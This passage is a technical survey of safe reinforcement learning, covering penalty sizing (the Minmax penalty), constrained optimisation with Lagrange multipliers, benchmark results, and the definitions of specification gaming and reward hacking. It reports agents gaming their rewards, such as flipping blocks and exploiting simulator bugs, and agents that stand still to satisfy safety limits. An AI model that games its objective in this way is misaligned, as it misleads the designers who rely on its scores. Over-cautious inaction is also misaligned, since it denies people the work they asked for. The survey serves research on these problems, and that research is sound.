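Thomas and colleagues based an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, on this calculation. The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to generate ten-step sequences. It receives the penalty for unsafe states in these sequences as well as for those it actually enters. The algorithm updates C during training, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.

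The theory extends to imperfect predictions if the agent uses a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and evaluates each action by the worst state in the set. An action is safe if its value under this pessimistic estimate is at least r_min/(1 − γ). But in the robot experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the predictions because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The guarantee therefore does not cover the algorithm they tested.

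Thomas and colleagues used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward, and an episode ended if the robot fell or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. Three of the standard tasks include a bonus for every step survived. They removed this bonus so that the ordinary reward would not already encourage safety.

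Over five training runs per task, the algorithm matched or exceeded the performance of several existing safe-learning methods that do not use a predictive model, with a fraction of their violations. With C set to 0, the algorithm learned about as quickly but had more violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but reward improved more slowly.

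These differences probably come more from how the agents explored than from a change in the optimal policy. Avoiding falls is a loose constraint for robots like these, so a skilled one would usually stay upright even with C = 0. The penalty makes an unskilled robot more cautious, which reduces violations during training but also slows learning.

Penalising the agent before the violation happens can reduce the effect of the delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an action will lead to an unsafe state, and subtracts λ times that probability from the reward on every step. It also stops an episode once the estimated risk passes a threshold.

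Their formula sets the minimum λ so that even the best unsafe trajectory has a lower return than the worst safe one of the same length. For an unsafe trajectory of 500 steps that starts with no risk, a risk threshold of 0.5, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ has to exceed about 27. With λ at that level, the agent loses about 13 to 27 points on each step after its risk passes the threshold, so the penalties begin well before the violation. The calculation assumes that risk rises linearly along the trajectory, which would not be true of a car whose situation changes suddenly. Zhang and Guo report that their method performs comparably to Thomas and colleagues' algorithm in simulated robot tasks, without needing a model of how the robot moves.

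### Why small differences in risk need large penalties

When chance affects the outcome, the penalty needed depends on how much an unsafe action raises the probability of a violation. In the slow-and-fast task, the penalty had to exceed 200. If the fast action's added risk were a tenth as large, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000.

With discounting, an agent may choose the more dangerous of two actions however large the penalty is. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of an immediate violation, and another has an 11% chance of a violation 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 10% of the full penalty for the first action and only about 4% for the second. The agent therefore prefers the second action, although it is more dangerous, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference.

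In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a probabilistic extension that uses a risk level p to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They define q as the minimum probability that an unacceptable action causes a violation within H steps. Their formula for the penalty C is valid only if qγᴴ is greater than p, where γ is the discount factor. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, so this condition can never hold. It could hold if there were a clear gap between the two kinds of action, for example if every acceptable action had a risk below 1% and every unacceptable one had a risk above 50%.

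### The Minmax penalty

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent itself calculates the penalty for entering an unsafe state, as the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. The method adds no settings to adjust and works with any learning algorithm that estimates values.

The theory behind this method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023). *ROSARL* covers undiscounted tasks in which every episode must end in a safe or an unsafe final state. It defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every state, whatever the other rewards are. This minimum can be greater than zero, because some risk may be unavoidable.

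The penalty depends on two properties of the environment, its diameter and its controllability. The diameter D is the highest expected number of steps to an ending under any policy that is certain to reach one. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. It is 1 if the policies are certain to lead to different kinds of ending, and 0 if the choice makes no difference.

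The 2023 paper calls the resulting threshold the Minmax penalty:

reward for an unsafe ending = (R_min − R_max) × D / controllability

If R_min is lower than this, the agent receives R_min instead. The formula uses the same logic as the slow-and-fast calculation. A riskier policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in ordinary rewards, and it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least the controllability. Dividing the maximum gain by the minimum increase in probability gives a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

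Read literally, the definition gives a controllability of 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two routes to the same goal. This makes the formula undefined, so the calculation has to exclude such pairs, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues do in their example.

That example is a "chain walk". From the start state, the agent can try to go straight to an unsafe ending or to a middle state that leads to the goal. With probability p, it goes to the one it didn't choose. From the middle state, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p on each step and otherwise stays there. The agent loses 1 point for each move.

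When p = 0, the safe route takes two steps and returns −2, while the unsafe ending is one step away. The optimal policy takes that one step if the penalty for it is the usual 1 point, but goes to the goal if the penalty is more than 2 points. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives the same 2-point threshold.

### Is any weaker penalty unsafe?

A penalty weaker than the Minmax penalty can still leave the optimal policy safe, although the 2023 paper also states that any weaker penalty makes it unsafe. A very small task provides a counterexample. The agent starts one step from the goal and two steps from a hazard, and it cannot turn back once it has moved towards the hazard. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and nothing happens by chance. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2.

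Going to the goal returns −1. Going to the hazard returns −1 for the first step, minus the penalty. A penalty of 0.5, a quarter of the Minmax penalty, lowers the hazard route's return to −1.5, which is enough to make the optimal policy safe.

The chain walk itself is another counterexample when p is above 0. The agent chooses the safer action at the start if the penalty exceeds 1 + 1/(1 − p), which is the cost of reaching the goal by way of the middle state. Below p = 0.5, this is much less than the formula gives:

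| Probability p that the first choice has the opposite effect | Controllability | Penalty that is actually needed | Penalty from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 20 |

The formula grows so quickly because it allows for the possibility that the riskier policy always gains the maximum reward. In the chain walk, however, the two policies become more similar in both risk and reward as p approaches 0.5, so the small difference in risk only has to outweigh a small difference in reward.

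*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, no longer presents the formula as an exact threshold. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that produces safe optimal policies whatever the task rewards are, and uses diameter and controllability to set lower and upper bounds on it. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every task. The formula is therefore more useful as a cautious estimate of the penalty than as its exact value.

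### What agents did with the learned penalty

In the 2023 experiments, the agent used the difference between its highest and lowest estimates instead of calculating controllability. This difference grew as accidents lowered its estimates of the most dangerous states.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 for entering lava in a small grid. The agent had to walk round a wall to a goal worth 1, and it lost 0.1 with each step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the one it had chosen. With small penalties, the agent learned policies that took it into the lava, while large penalties made training longer. When the agent estimated the penalty itself, it had a low failure rate without the longest training times.

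When random actions became more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still increased, because it started next to the lava and could slip in before any policy could help.

A harder test used a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. A simple robot had to reach a series of goals on a flat surface with several hazards. It earned reward for moving towards each goal and for reaching it. A collision gave it a reward of −1 and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 1,000 steps. One standard algorithm and two constrained methods, which limit a separate safety cost, earned high returns but collided often. Adding the learned penalty to the standard algorithm greatly reduced its collision rate across ten training runs but lowered its returns.

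The higher returns alongside more collisions suggest that the original reward favoured some risk. A robot that hurried towards goals could collect enough reward in a short time to make up for the −1 penalty and the early end of the episode. The larger penalty made collisions harder to offset.

In a simpler task with one large hazard between the robot and its goal, random disturbances had little effect on the failure rate or return. This experiment had only five runs per setting, and the robot had plenty of room to go around the hazard.

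A penalty that minimises risk regardless of reward may be larger than a designer wants. In the driving example, suppose that even the best possible driver crashes once in a million trips. If the penalty for a crash exceeds about 100 million points, an agent that can choose to stay parked will never drive. This reduces the risk to zero but makes the car useless. Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that achieves the lowest possible risk, whereas Knox and colleagues ask for one that matches the risk people are willing to accept.

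The method also applies the same penalty to every unsafe ending. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a person, and suggest scaling the penalty to the severity of the harm. Their theory covers only violations that end the episode, so it would not apply to a car that runs a stop sign and drives on.

### Problems that a larger penalty does not solve

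A larger penalty does not address hazards that nobody has listed. *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* gives a theoretical guarantee that does not require a list. If a sufficiently simple program can detect an event, the agent's reward-maximising policy will not cause that event before a mentor has done so. This would cover many hazards that a designer forgot, but not those that the mentor has already caused or that are too complicated to describe in a short program.

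An agent also has to learn which states are penalised, and unless it starts with a reliable model or a safe policy, it does so by entering them. Zhang and Guo accept that violations are inevitable early in training in an unfamiliar environment, and aim for the agent to learn from them quickly. In the algorithm from the 2023 *ROSARL* paper, the estimates start at 0, so the first accidents carry little or no penalty. The penalty becomes large enough only after the agent has some experience, which may include many violations.

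Finding the right penalty by trial and error is acceptable in a simulator, where the designer can discard the early agents. On a real robot, the damage has already happened by the time the penalty is the right size. In *Safe-support Q-learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) object to penalty methods for this reason. They propose collecting all the training data with a policy that stays within a set of safe states, so that the agent can learn without visiting any unsafe ones. The method assumes that such a policy is already available and that it does stay within the safe set.

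The calculations above hold only for the environment they describe, so a well-chosen penalty may not keep even a fully trained agent safe if conditions change. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) describes as an open question how to learn policies that stay safe under unknown disturbances.

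## Keeping safety apart from reward: constraints and what they guarantee

Researchers can record safety violations separately from the reward and set a limit on them, instead of penalising them. The agent then has to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

### Robots that ignore a speed limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to Safety Gym in which the simulator reports a reward and a safety cost separately at every step. In its velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 on each step it exceeds a speed limit. Speeding does not reduce the reward or end the episode.

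In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged "ant" robot on this task with four standard methods that ignore the cost. All four repeatedly adjust the policy to raise the return, and differ mainly in how they limit the size of each adjustment. The last row of the table shows a fifth method, which tries to keep the average cost per episode below 25.

| Training method | Average return | Average safety cost |
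|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 5,292 | 919 |
| Natural policy gradient | 5,547 | 896 |
| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | 6,027 | 933 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | 5,978 | 958 |
| PPO with a cost limit of 25 | 3,262 | 12 |

The task builds on version 4 of a standard ant robot. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* gives a maximum episode length of 1,000 steps for that version, and Farama Foundation's *Ant* gives the same figure for version 5. The cost therefore cannot exceed 1,000, which means the four unconstrained robots broke the speed limit on at least 90% to 96% of their steps, depending on the robot.

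These violations earn more reward. According to the Farama Foundation, the ant earns 1 point per step for staying healthy, plus a reward equal to its forward speed, minus penalties for effort and contact forces. The speed limit is about 2.62, so an ant that stays within it can earn at most 3.62 points per step, or 3,622 per episode. All four unconstrained agents earned well over 5,000, which no safe policy could match.

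Agents that optimise the reward better tend to commit more violations here, because a robot has to learn to run fast before it can exceed the speed limit. The pattern is clearest in the one-legged hopper. The four unconstrained hoppers had returns of 2,047, 2,337, 2,614 and 3,218, and their costs rose in the same order, from 448 to 550, 588 and 882. Part of this rise may come from longer episodes, since a hopper that falls early has less time to collect either reward or cost.

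Higher return no longer reliably comes with higher cost once a robot speeds almost all the time. Among the ants, the natural policy gradient had a higher return than the plain policy gradient but a slightly lower cost. The *Safety-Gymnasium* tests also compare two methods in which several agents each control part of a robot's body. One method had the higher return on all eight tasks and the higher average cost, but its cost was higher on only four of them. On a humanoid, for example, its return was 2,718 compared with 975 for the other method, and its cost was 430 compared with 159. Its cost was lower on the other four tasks, but on three of those the other method's cost was already 950 or more, which left little room for an increase.

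### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the usual states, actions, transition rule and reward, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. The unconstrained ants have excellent values of J_R, but they are not candidates for the solution because their J_C is far above 25.

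The optimal policy uses the entire cost limit if violations bring extra reward. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the speed limit is half the top speed of a robot trained with PPO, which puts the ant's top speed at about 5.2. Each step at top speed earns about 2.6 points more than a step at the speed limit, ignoring effort. Under a cost limit of 25, an optimal ant would therefore exceed the speed limit on about 25 steps per episode and gain about 65 points.

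Formal definitions usually discount the cost as well as the reward, but the costs in the table are undiscounted totals. Discounting gives little weight to violations that come late. Suppose an ant obeys the speed limit for 500 steps and then breaks it on each of the remaining 500. Its total cost is 500, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost from the start is only about 0.65. The ant would therefore satisfy a limit of 25 on the discounted cost.

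### A price that changes during training

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost in points of reward. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + k (J_C(π) − d))

The number k sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty for violations rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but the penalty never drops below zero.

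At any point in training, the agent is still maximising reward minus a penalty, as in the previous section, but now the designer chooses the acceptable number of violations and training searches for the penalty that produces it. With a fixed penalty of 1 per step, the ant would speed all the time, because speeding gains 2.6. A fixed penalty of 3 would stop it, until someone doubled the forward reward and raised the gain to 5.2. A multiplier, which is a penalty adjusted during training, would then rise until speeding no longer increased reward minus penalty.

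The method can meet its limit on average without ever finding a policy that meets it exactly. Suppose the limit is 25 speeding steps per round and an ant responds perfectly to the penalty for speeding. It speeds on all 1,000 steps of a round when the penalty is below 2.6, and on none when the penalty is above 2.6. After each round, the method changes the penalty in proportion to the gap between the number of speeding steps and the limit. A fast round exceeds the limit by 975 and a slow round falls short of it by 25, so it takes 39 slow rounds to undo the effect of one fast round. In the long run, the ant therefore speeds in one round out of 40. Its average over training is exactly 25 speeding steps per round, but the policy that the designer saves at the end speeds on either all 1,000 steps or none.

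A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, so real training is less extreme. Even so, PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, swung noticeably between very unsafe and very safe behaviour in the *Safety-Gymnasium* tests. A variant that also responds to how fast the cost is changing spent less time in the very unsafe range. A high starting value for the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety penalty, makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from learning the task. Adjusting the multiplier at a high rate makes the swings worse.

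Across the six single-robot velocity tasks in those tests, PPO-Lag reduced cost by 98% and return by 45% compared with ordinary PPO. Most of that lost return was unavoidable under the speed limit. The constrained ant in the *OmniSafe* table had a return of 3,262, about 90% of the 3,622 possible without exceeding the limit.

However, the Lagrangian version of TRPO averaged a cost of about 60 on the humanoid in both sets of tests, more than twice the limit.

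### Three different guarantees

Two robots can both average 25 violations per episode if one commits 25 in every episode and the other commits 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. A limit on the expected number of violations treats them as equal. If a single violation can kill someone, the second robot is far safer, because it breaks the rule in only 2.5% of episodes. The first may be preferable when a violation means a little extra wear on a joint, because it never does much damage at once.

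Researchers use the word "safe" for at least three different conditions:

| Guarantee | Formal condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Limited expected cost | E[total cost] ≤ 25 | 25 violations in every episode, or 1,000 in one out of 40 |
| Limited probability of any violation | P(total cost > 0) ≤ 2.5% | Any number of violations in one episode out of 40 |
| No violation at any step | P(total cost > 0) = 0 | Only harms that the cost function leaves out |

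If each violation adds 1 to an episode's cost, the probability of at least one violation in an episode can't exceed the expected cost. An expected cost of 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. An expected cost of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability is never more than 1.

The average cost can also be within the limit even when some training runs or evaluations exceed it. On one *OmniSafe* task, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 21.7, just within the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 32. If every result had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 9, so some results must have broken the limit.

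To guarantee no violations, designers usually have to restrict what the agent can do, since a trained policy might be wrong. *ViGIS* (2025), for example, restricts a cart-pole agent to a safe set of policies. For indefinite balancing, such a set would have to exclude policies that let the cart drift slowly off the track. Designers can also use a shield, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both approaches require the designer to know correctly how the system moves. If the real track is shorter or the real motor weaker than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer applies.

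### Training with a tolerance of zero

A limit of 25 makes little sense for collisions. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) therefore tested ten established constrained methods with the limit set to 0, along with a new method. Costs are never negative, so a policy whose expected cost is 0 has no chance of a violation. In principle, then, a zero limit gives the strongest of the three guarantees.

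A zero limit causes problems for the Lagrangian method because the measured cost can never fall below it, so the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) can only stay the same or rise. Violations made while the agent is still unskilled push the weight up, and it stays up after the agent has become competent. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the weight's starting value. If it is too low, the agent may remain unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent may stay overcautious for the rest of training.

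Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), another standard method, has a different weakness. When its policy breaks the limit, it ignores reward and makes whatever small change reduces cost the most. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task, which can be pictured as a room containing a reward and a hazard. The best policy is to enter the room and avoid the hazard. But an agent that sometimes touches the hazard can also touch it less by entering less often, and CPO never increases its probability of entering. An agent that starts with a 50% chance of entering can therefore earn at most half the available reward.

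SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest possible reduction in cost. In the example, this leaves the agent some freedom to learn what to do inside the room. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the highest return available at that cost.

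The practical version works from sampled data and does not inherit this guarantee. Wagner and colleagues trained it on seven tasks, with five runs each. The share of episodes without a violation ranged from 66% on the hardest task to nearly 100% for the hopper with a speed limit. On the hardest task, a simulated car drives to goals among many hazards:

| Method, limit of 0 | Episodes without a violation | Average return | Average cost |
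|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 27% | 6.0 | 86 |
| PPO-Lag | 45% | 2.6 | 54 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 2.1 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lag | 75% | 0.3 | 16 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.9 | 13 |
| C-TRPO | 89% | −2.1 | 8.5 |

Safer methods had lower returns. The reward includes a bonus for getting closer to the goal, so the safest cars' negative returns suggest that they tended to move away from it. SB-TRPO was the safest method that made real progress, but its return was small. Ordinary PPO had a return of about 32 and a cost of 216 on this task in the *Safety-Gymnasium* tests.

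SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy the usual limit of 25, but one episode in three contained a violation, and those episodes must have averaged more than 50 violations each. The overall average looks safe because the other two-thirds of episodes had none.

None of the eleven methods eliminated violations on the harder tasks, so the algorithm is probably not the only cause. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the cost signal is too sparse and the estimates from sampled episodes too noisy. They recommend separate safeguards when deploying such an agent. Their results cover only finished policies, because they assume training happens in a simulator where violations do no harm.

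### Limiting the chance of a first violation

Two methods from 2026 measure how likely an agent is to get through without a violation, or how soon one will come, instead of adding violations up. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each step a probability of "survival", α, which falls as violations become more serious:

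α = exp(−λc)

Here c is the cost of the step, and λ sets how strictly violations count. The method multiplies both the step's reward and the discount factor by α, so a violation reduces the agent's current reward and all its future reward. *CaT* uses a similar idea for legged robots. Milosevic and colleagues add a proof that this procedure corresponds to a constrained problem with a limit on the probability of survival up to a random time.

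This measure gives very different results for the two robots that average 25 violations. With λ = 0.2, a value from the paper's walking experiments, the robot with 25 violations in every episode has a survival probability of exp(−5), or 0.7%, per episode. The robot with 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40 survives 97.5% of the time.

Survival probability has the opposite weakness to expected cost, because it doesn't depend on how many violations an unsafe episode contains. If the second robot committed 100 violations in its one bad episode instead of 1,000, its expected cost would fall from 25 to 2.5, but its survival probability would still be 97.5%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that expected cost can grow without limit while survival probability stays the same.

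Their tests on Safety-Gymnasium reflect this mismatch, because the benchmark's tasks limit total cost. In one task, a simple robot moves to a series of goals, and neither of their two algorithms met the cost limit of 25 after a million training steps. After three million, one algorithm had an average cost of 23.3 and a return of 18.1. In another task, a car presses buttons, and their method either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. They state that the method gives no guarantee for individual steps, since it discourages unsafe actions but does not forbid them.

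Another weakness of expected cost is that it doesn't directly indicate whether the agent's current state will lead to a violation later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) addresses this by looking for the states from which a given policy will never cause a violation, which excludes irrecoverable states.

For this purpose, they train a network to estimate a risk F for each state x:

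F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) · E[F(x′)]

Here s(x) measures how badly the current state violates the constraints, from 0 for a safe state to nearly 1 for a severe violation, and x′ is the next state. If s were exactly 1 for every violation, F would equal the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. For a car certain to hit a pedestrian in 70 steps, F is about 0.49 at γ = 0.99, so the estimate gives a warning well before the collision. If F is 0, the policy will never cause a violation from that state.

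Values of F between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. A state with a 49% chance of an immediate crash and no risk afterwards has almost the same F as one in which a crash is certain in 70 steps. A designer therefore can't treat a limit on F as a limit on the probability of a crash.

The method compares the direction that raises the return fastest with the direction that lowers F fastest. If the two conflict, so that improving the return would increase the risk, it subtracts from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, every such update increases the return and reduces the risk. In an emergency-braking task, the trained policy stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated and performed on average 1.05% below the optimum.

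The proof does not cover errors in the estimated directions, which are unavoidable in practice. The paper also proves that, under further assumptions, the policy gets close to the minimum risk after a limited number of updates, but in some tasks that minimum may be above zero.

### Someone still writes the cost function

A designer who separates cost from reward must still decide what counts as a cost. The ant's speed limit is based on the performance of a trained robot, not on the speed at which a robot might break or injure someone. Safety-Gymnasium has also changed its limits between versions, raising the hopper's from about 0.37 to 0.74 and lowering the humanoid's from about 2.35 to 1.41. The same movement can therefore be allowed in one version and a violation in another. A hopper moving at 0.5 breaks only the older limit, and a humanoid moving at 2 breaks only the newer one.

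A cost function can also assign the same cost to very different violations. An ant just over the speed limit and one at twice the limit both incur a cost of 1 per step. An agent that uses its allowance of 25 violations therefore has no reason to speed only slightly, and the forward reward encourages it to go as fast as it can.

Researchers must also choose the size of the allowance. Wagner and colleagues object that a positive limit mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that researchers adjust to make training work. When they raised the limit for the established methods from 0 to 15, agents on easier tasks became much less safe without gaining much more reward. On harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

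### Agents that stay safe by doing nothing

Constraints can also make an agent fail at its task. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, placed an ant robot in a C-shaped maze. It had 500 steps to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step spent too close to a wall, with a limit of 25. Under three established methods, SafeDreamer, CUP and FOCOPS, the robot never reached the goal. Its average costs were 13, 7 and 19, which were within the limit mainly because it stood still.

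Gorbov and colleagues use one policy to choose a nearby subgoal and another to move the robot towards it. A trained classifier estimates whether each subgoal is safe, and a learned model of the robot predicts its next movements so that training can discourage unsafe ones. The agent reached the goal in 88% of attempts, with an average cost of 15.2.

Its success proves that the task and the cost limit were compatible, at least on average. The agents that stood still had failed to learn a better policy that the constraint allowed. Dividing the task into subgoals probably explains its success, because a simpler two-level agent with a Lagrange multiplier also reached the goal in about nine attempts out of ten. The reward was based on straight-line distance, so a robot without subgoals had little incentive to go around the wall.

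Gorbov and colleagues describe their method as consistently within the cost limit across training runs, but in the C-shaped maze its cost averaged 15.2 with a standard deviation of 17.3. That much spread is possible only if some results were above the limit of 25. In a harder, W-shaped maze, they set the limit at 200, which lets the robot spend two-fifths of a full episode too close to a wall. Their agent had an average cost of 183 and reached the goal in 35% of attempts.

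It is harder to tell why agents fail when nobody has found a policy that is both safe and successful. In one *Safety-Gymnasium* task, an ant has to reach goals among many hazards. Ordinary PPO earned a reward of 86 with a cost of 166, while PPO-Lag earned 1 with a cost of 0. TRPO-Lag earned 4.4 with a cost of 13, within the limit of 25, so PPO-Lag had not found the best policy its constraint allowed. But the highest reward among the eight constrained methods was only 6.3, with a cost of 54, which is over the limit. The low rewards could reflect poor learning, or the hazards may leave no safe way to earn much more.

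## When reaching an unsafe state is specification gaming

The ants that broke the speed limit on nearly every step earned more reward than any ant that obeyed it. Researchers call some mismatches of this kind specification gaming, but they define the term differently, so some safety violations count under one definition but not another.

### What the term covers

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

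The specification includes the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment. An agent that exploits a bug in the simulator is therefore also gaming the specification. For example, one simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which its designer had wrongly assumed the simulated physics would prevent.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had earlier sorted accidents by their origin in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A wrong objective can lead to side effects, where the agent damages something the objective leaves out, or to reward hacking, where it scores well without doing the task. Other accidents come from the learning process, through unsafe exploration or a change in conditions after training ("distributional shift"). A third origin is an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. Krakovna and colleagues' definition can cover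 both side effects and reward hacking, but not a random exploratory action that goes wrong, because that action does not serve the stated objective.

Deciding whether an unsafe state is the result of specification gaming requires knowing what the designer intended. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, write the intention down beforehand. Each of their small test environments has a reward, which the agent receives, and a "performance function", hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. A failure is a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they agree.

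### When a reward is hackable

With the reward and the intention both written as numbers, it is possible to ask whether improving one can worsen the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the designer's real objective the true reward and the one used in training the proxy. If J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its return under the proxy, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ such that

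J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of proxy and true reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but 0 for the kitchen, it is unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy reward never comes with a worse result for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out of the reward if all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes, which is rarely true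 when one of the omitted details is a serious hazard.

Hackability also depends on which policies the agent can adopt. Skalse and colleagues prove that if it can adopt any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If we picture policies as points on a map, each reward is a uniform slope across it. Unless the two slopes point in the same direction, some small step leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, because that set still leaves room for a small step in any direction.

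With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always does if the set contains at least two policies with different behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. This requirement is needed because, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that isn't indifferent between them must either agree with that ranking or reverse it.

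A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. In cart-pole, suppose one policy drops the pole in the middle of the track on step 50, and another balances it until step 150 and then leaves the track. The second policy has the higher return, but a designer who considers a falling pole harmless and a runaway cart dangerous would prefer the first, so the reward is hackable. Yet the optimal policy balances the pole and stays on the track until the time limit, which is what the designer wants.

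Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability, even if the policy is so complicated that training is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. A cart-pole agent that balances until the time limit would not count as reward hacking under this test. However, the result depends on the base policy. If the base driver crashes on 10% of trips, an optimised car that crashes on 8% may not count either, even if it crashes because crashing increases its proxy return.

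### Five violations

| Violation | Does it raise the expected return? | Specification gaming? | Place in the 2016 division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car crosses the border to stop losing points | Yes | Yes | Reward hacking |
| A robot speeds because speed earns reward | Yes | Depends on what counts as the specification | Side effect or reward hacking |
| A car runs stop signs that the reward omits | Yes | Yes, if the designer wanted the signs obeyed | Side effect |
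| A cart leaves the track through learning error | No | No | No clear place |
| A car takes a risk that its designer accepted | Yes | No | Outside it |

The border exit in Mountain Car is the easiest case to classify. It is specification gaming if crossing the border increases the agent's reward, because the task was not designed to get cars over the border. The agents that Zolfagharian and colleagues trained lost reward by crossing, so their crossings were not specification gaming.

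Speeding robots are harder to classify because Safety-Gymnasium specifies the speed limit as a cost separate from the reward. If the specification is the reward alone, a speeding robot satisfies it while breaking the limit, which is gaming. If the specification includes the cost, the robot fails to satisfy it, so Krakovna and colleagues' definition doesn't apply. The second reading fits the experiments better because the researchers deliberately withheld the cost from the four unconstrained training methods and used them for comparison. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair on either reading, provided that the true reward gives enough weight to the limit.

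The car that ignores stop signs does reach its destination, so it achieves part of the intended outcome. It is gaming the specification if its designers also intended it to obey the signs, as they presumably did for a public road. The case is different when the agent gains nothing from a hazard that the reward omits. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two equally long routes, one of which crosses a flower bed. Both routes earn the same reward, and the robot may cross the flowers simply because training happened to settle on that route. The damage is a side effect, but it does not improve the robot's score, so it is a stretch to call this gaming.

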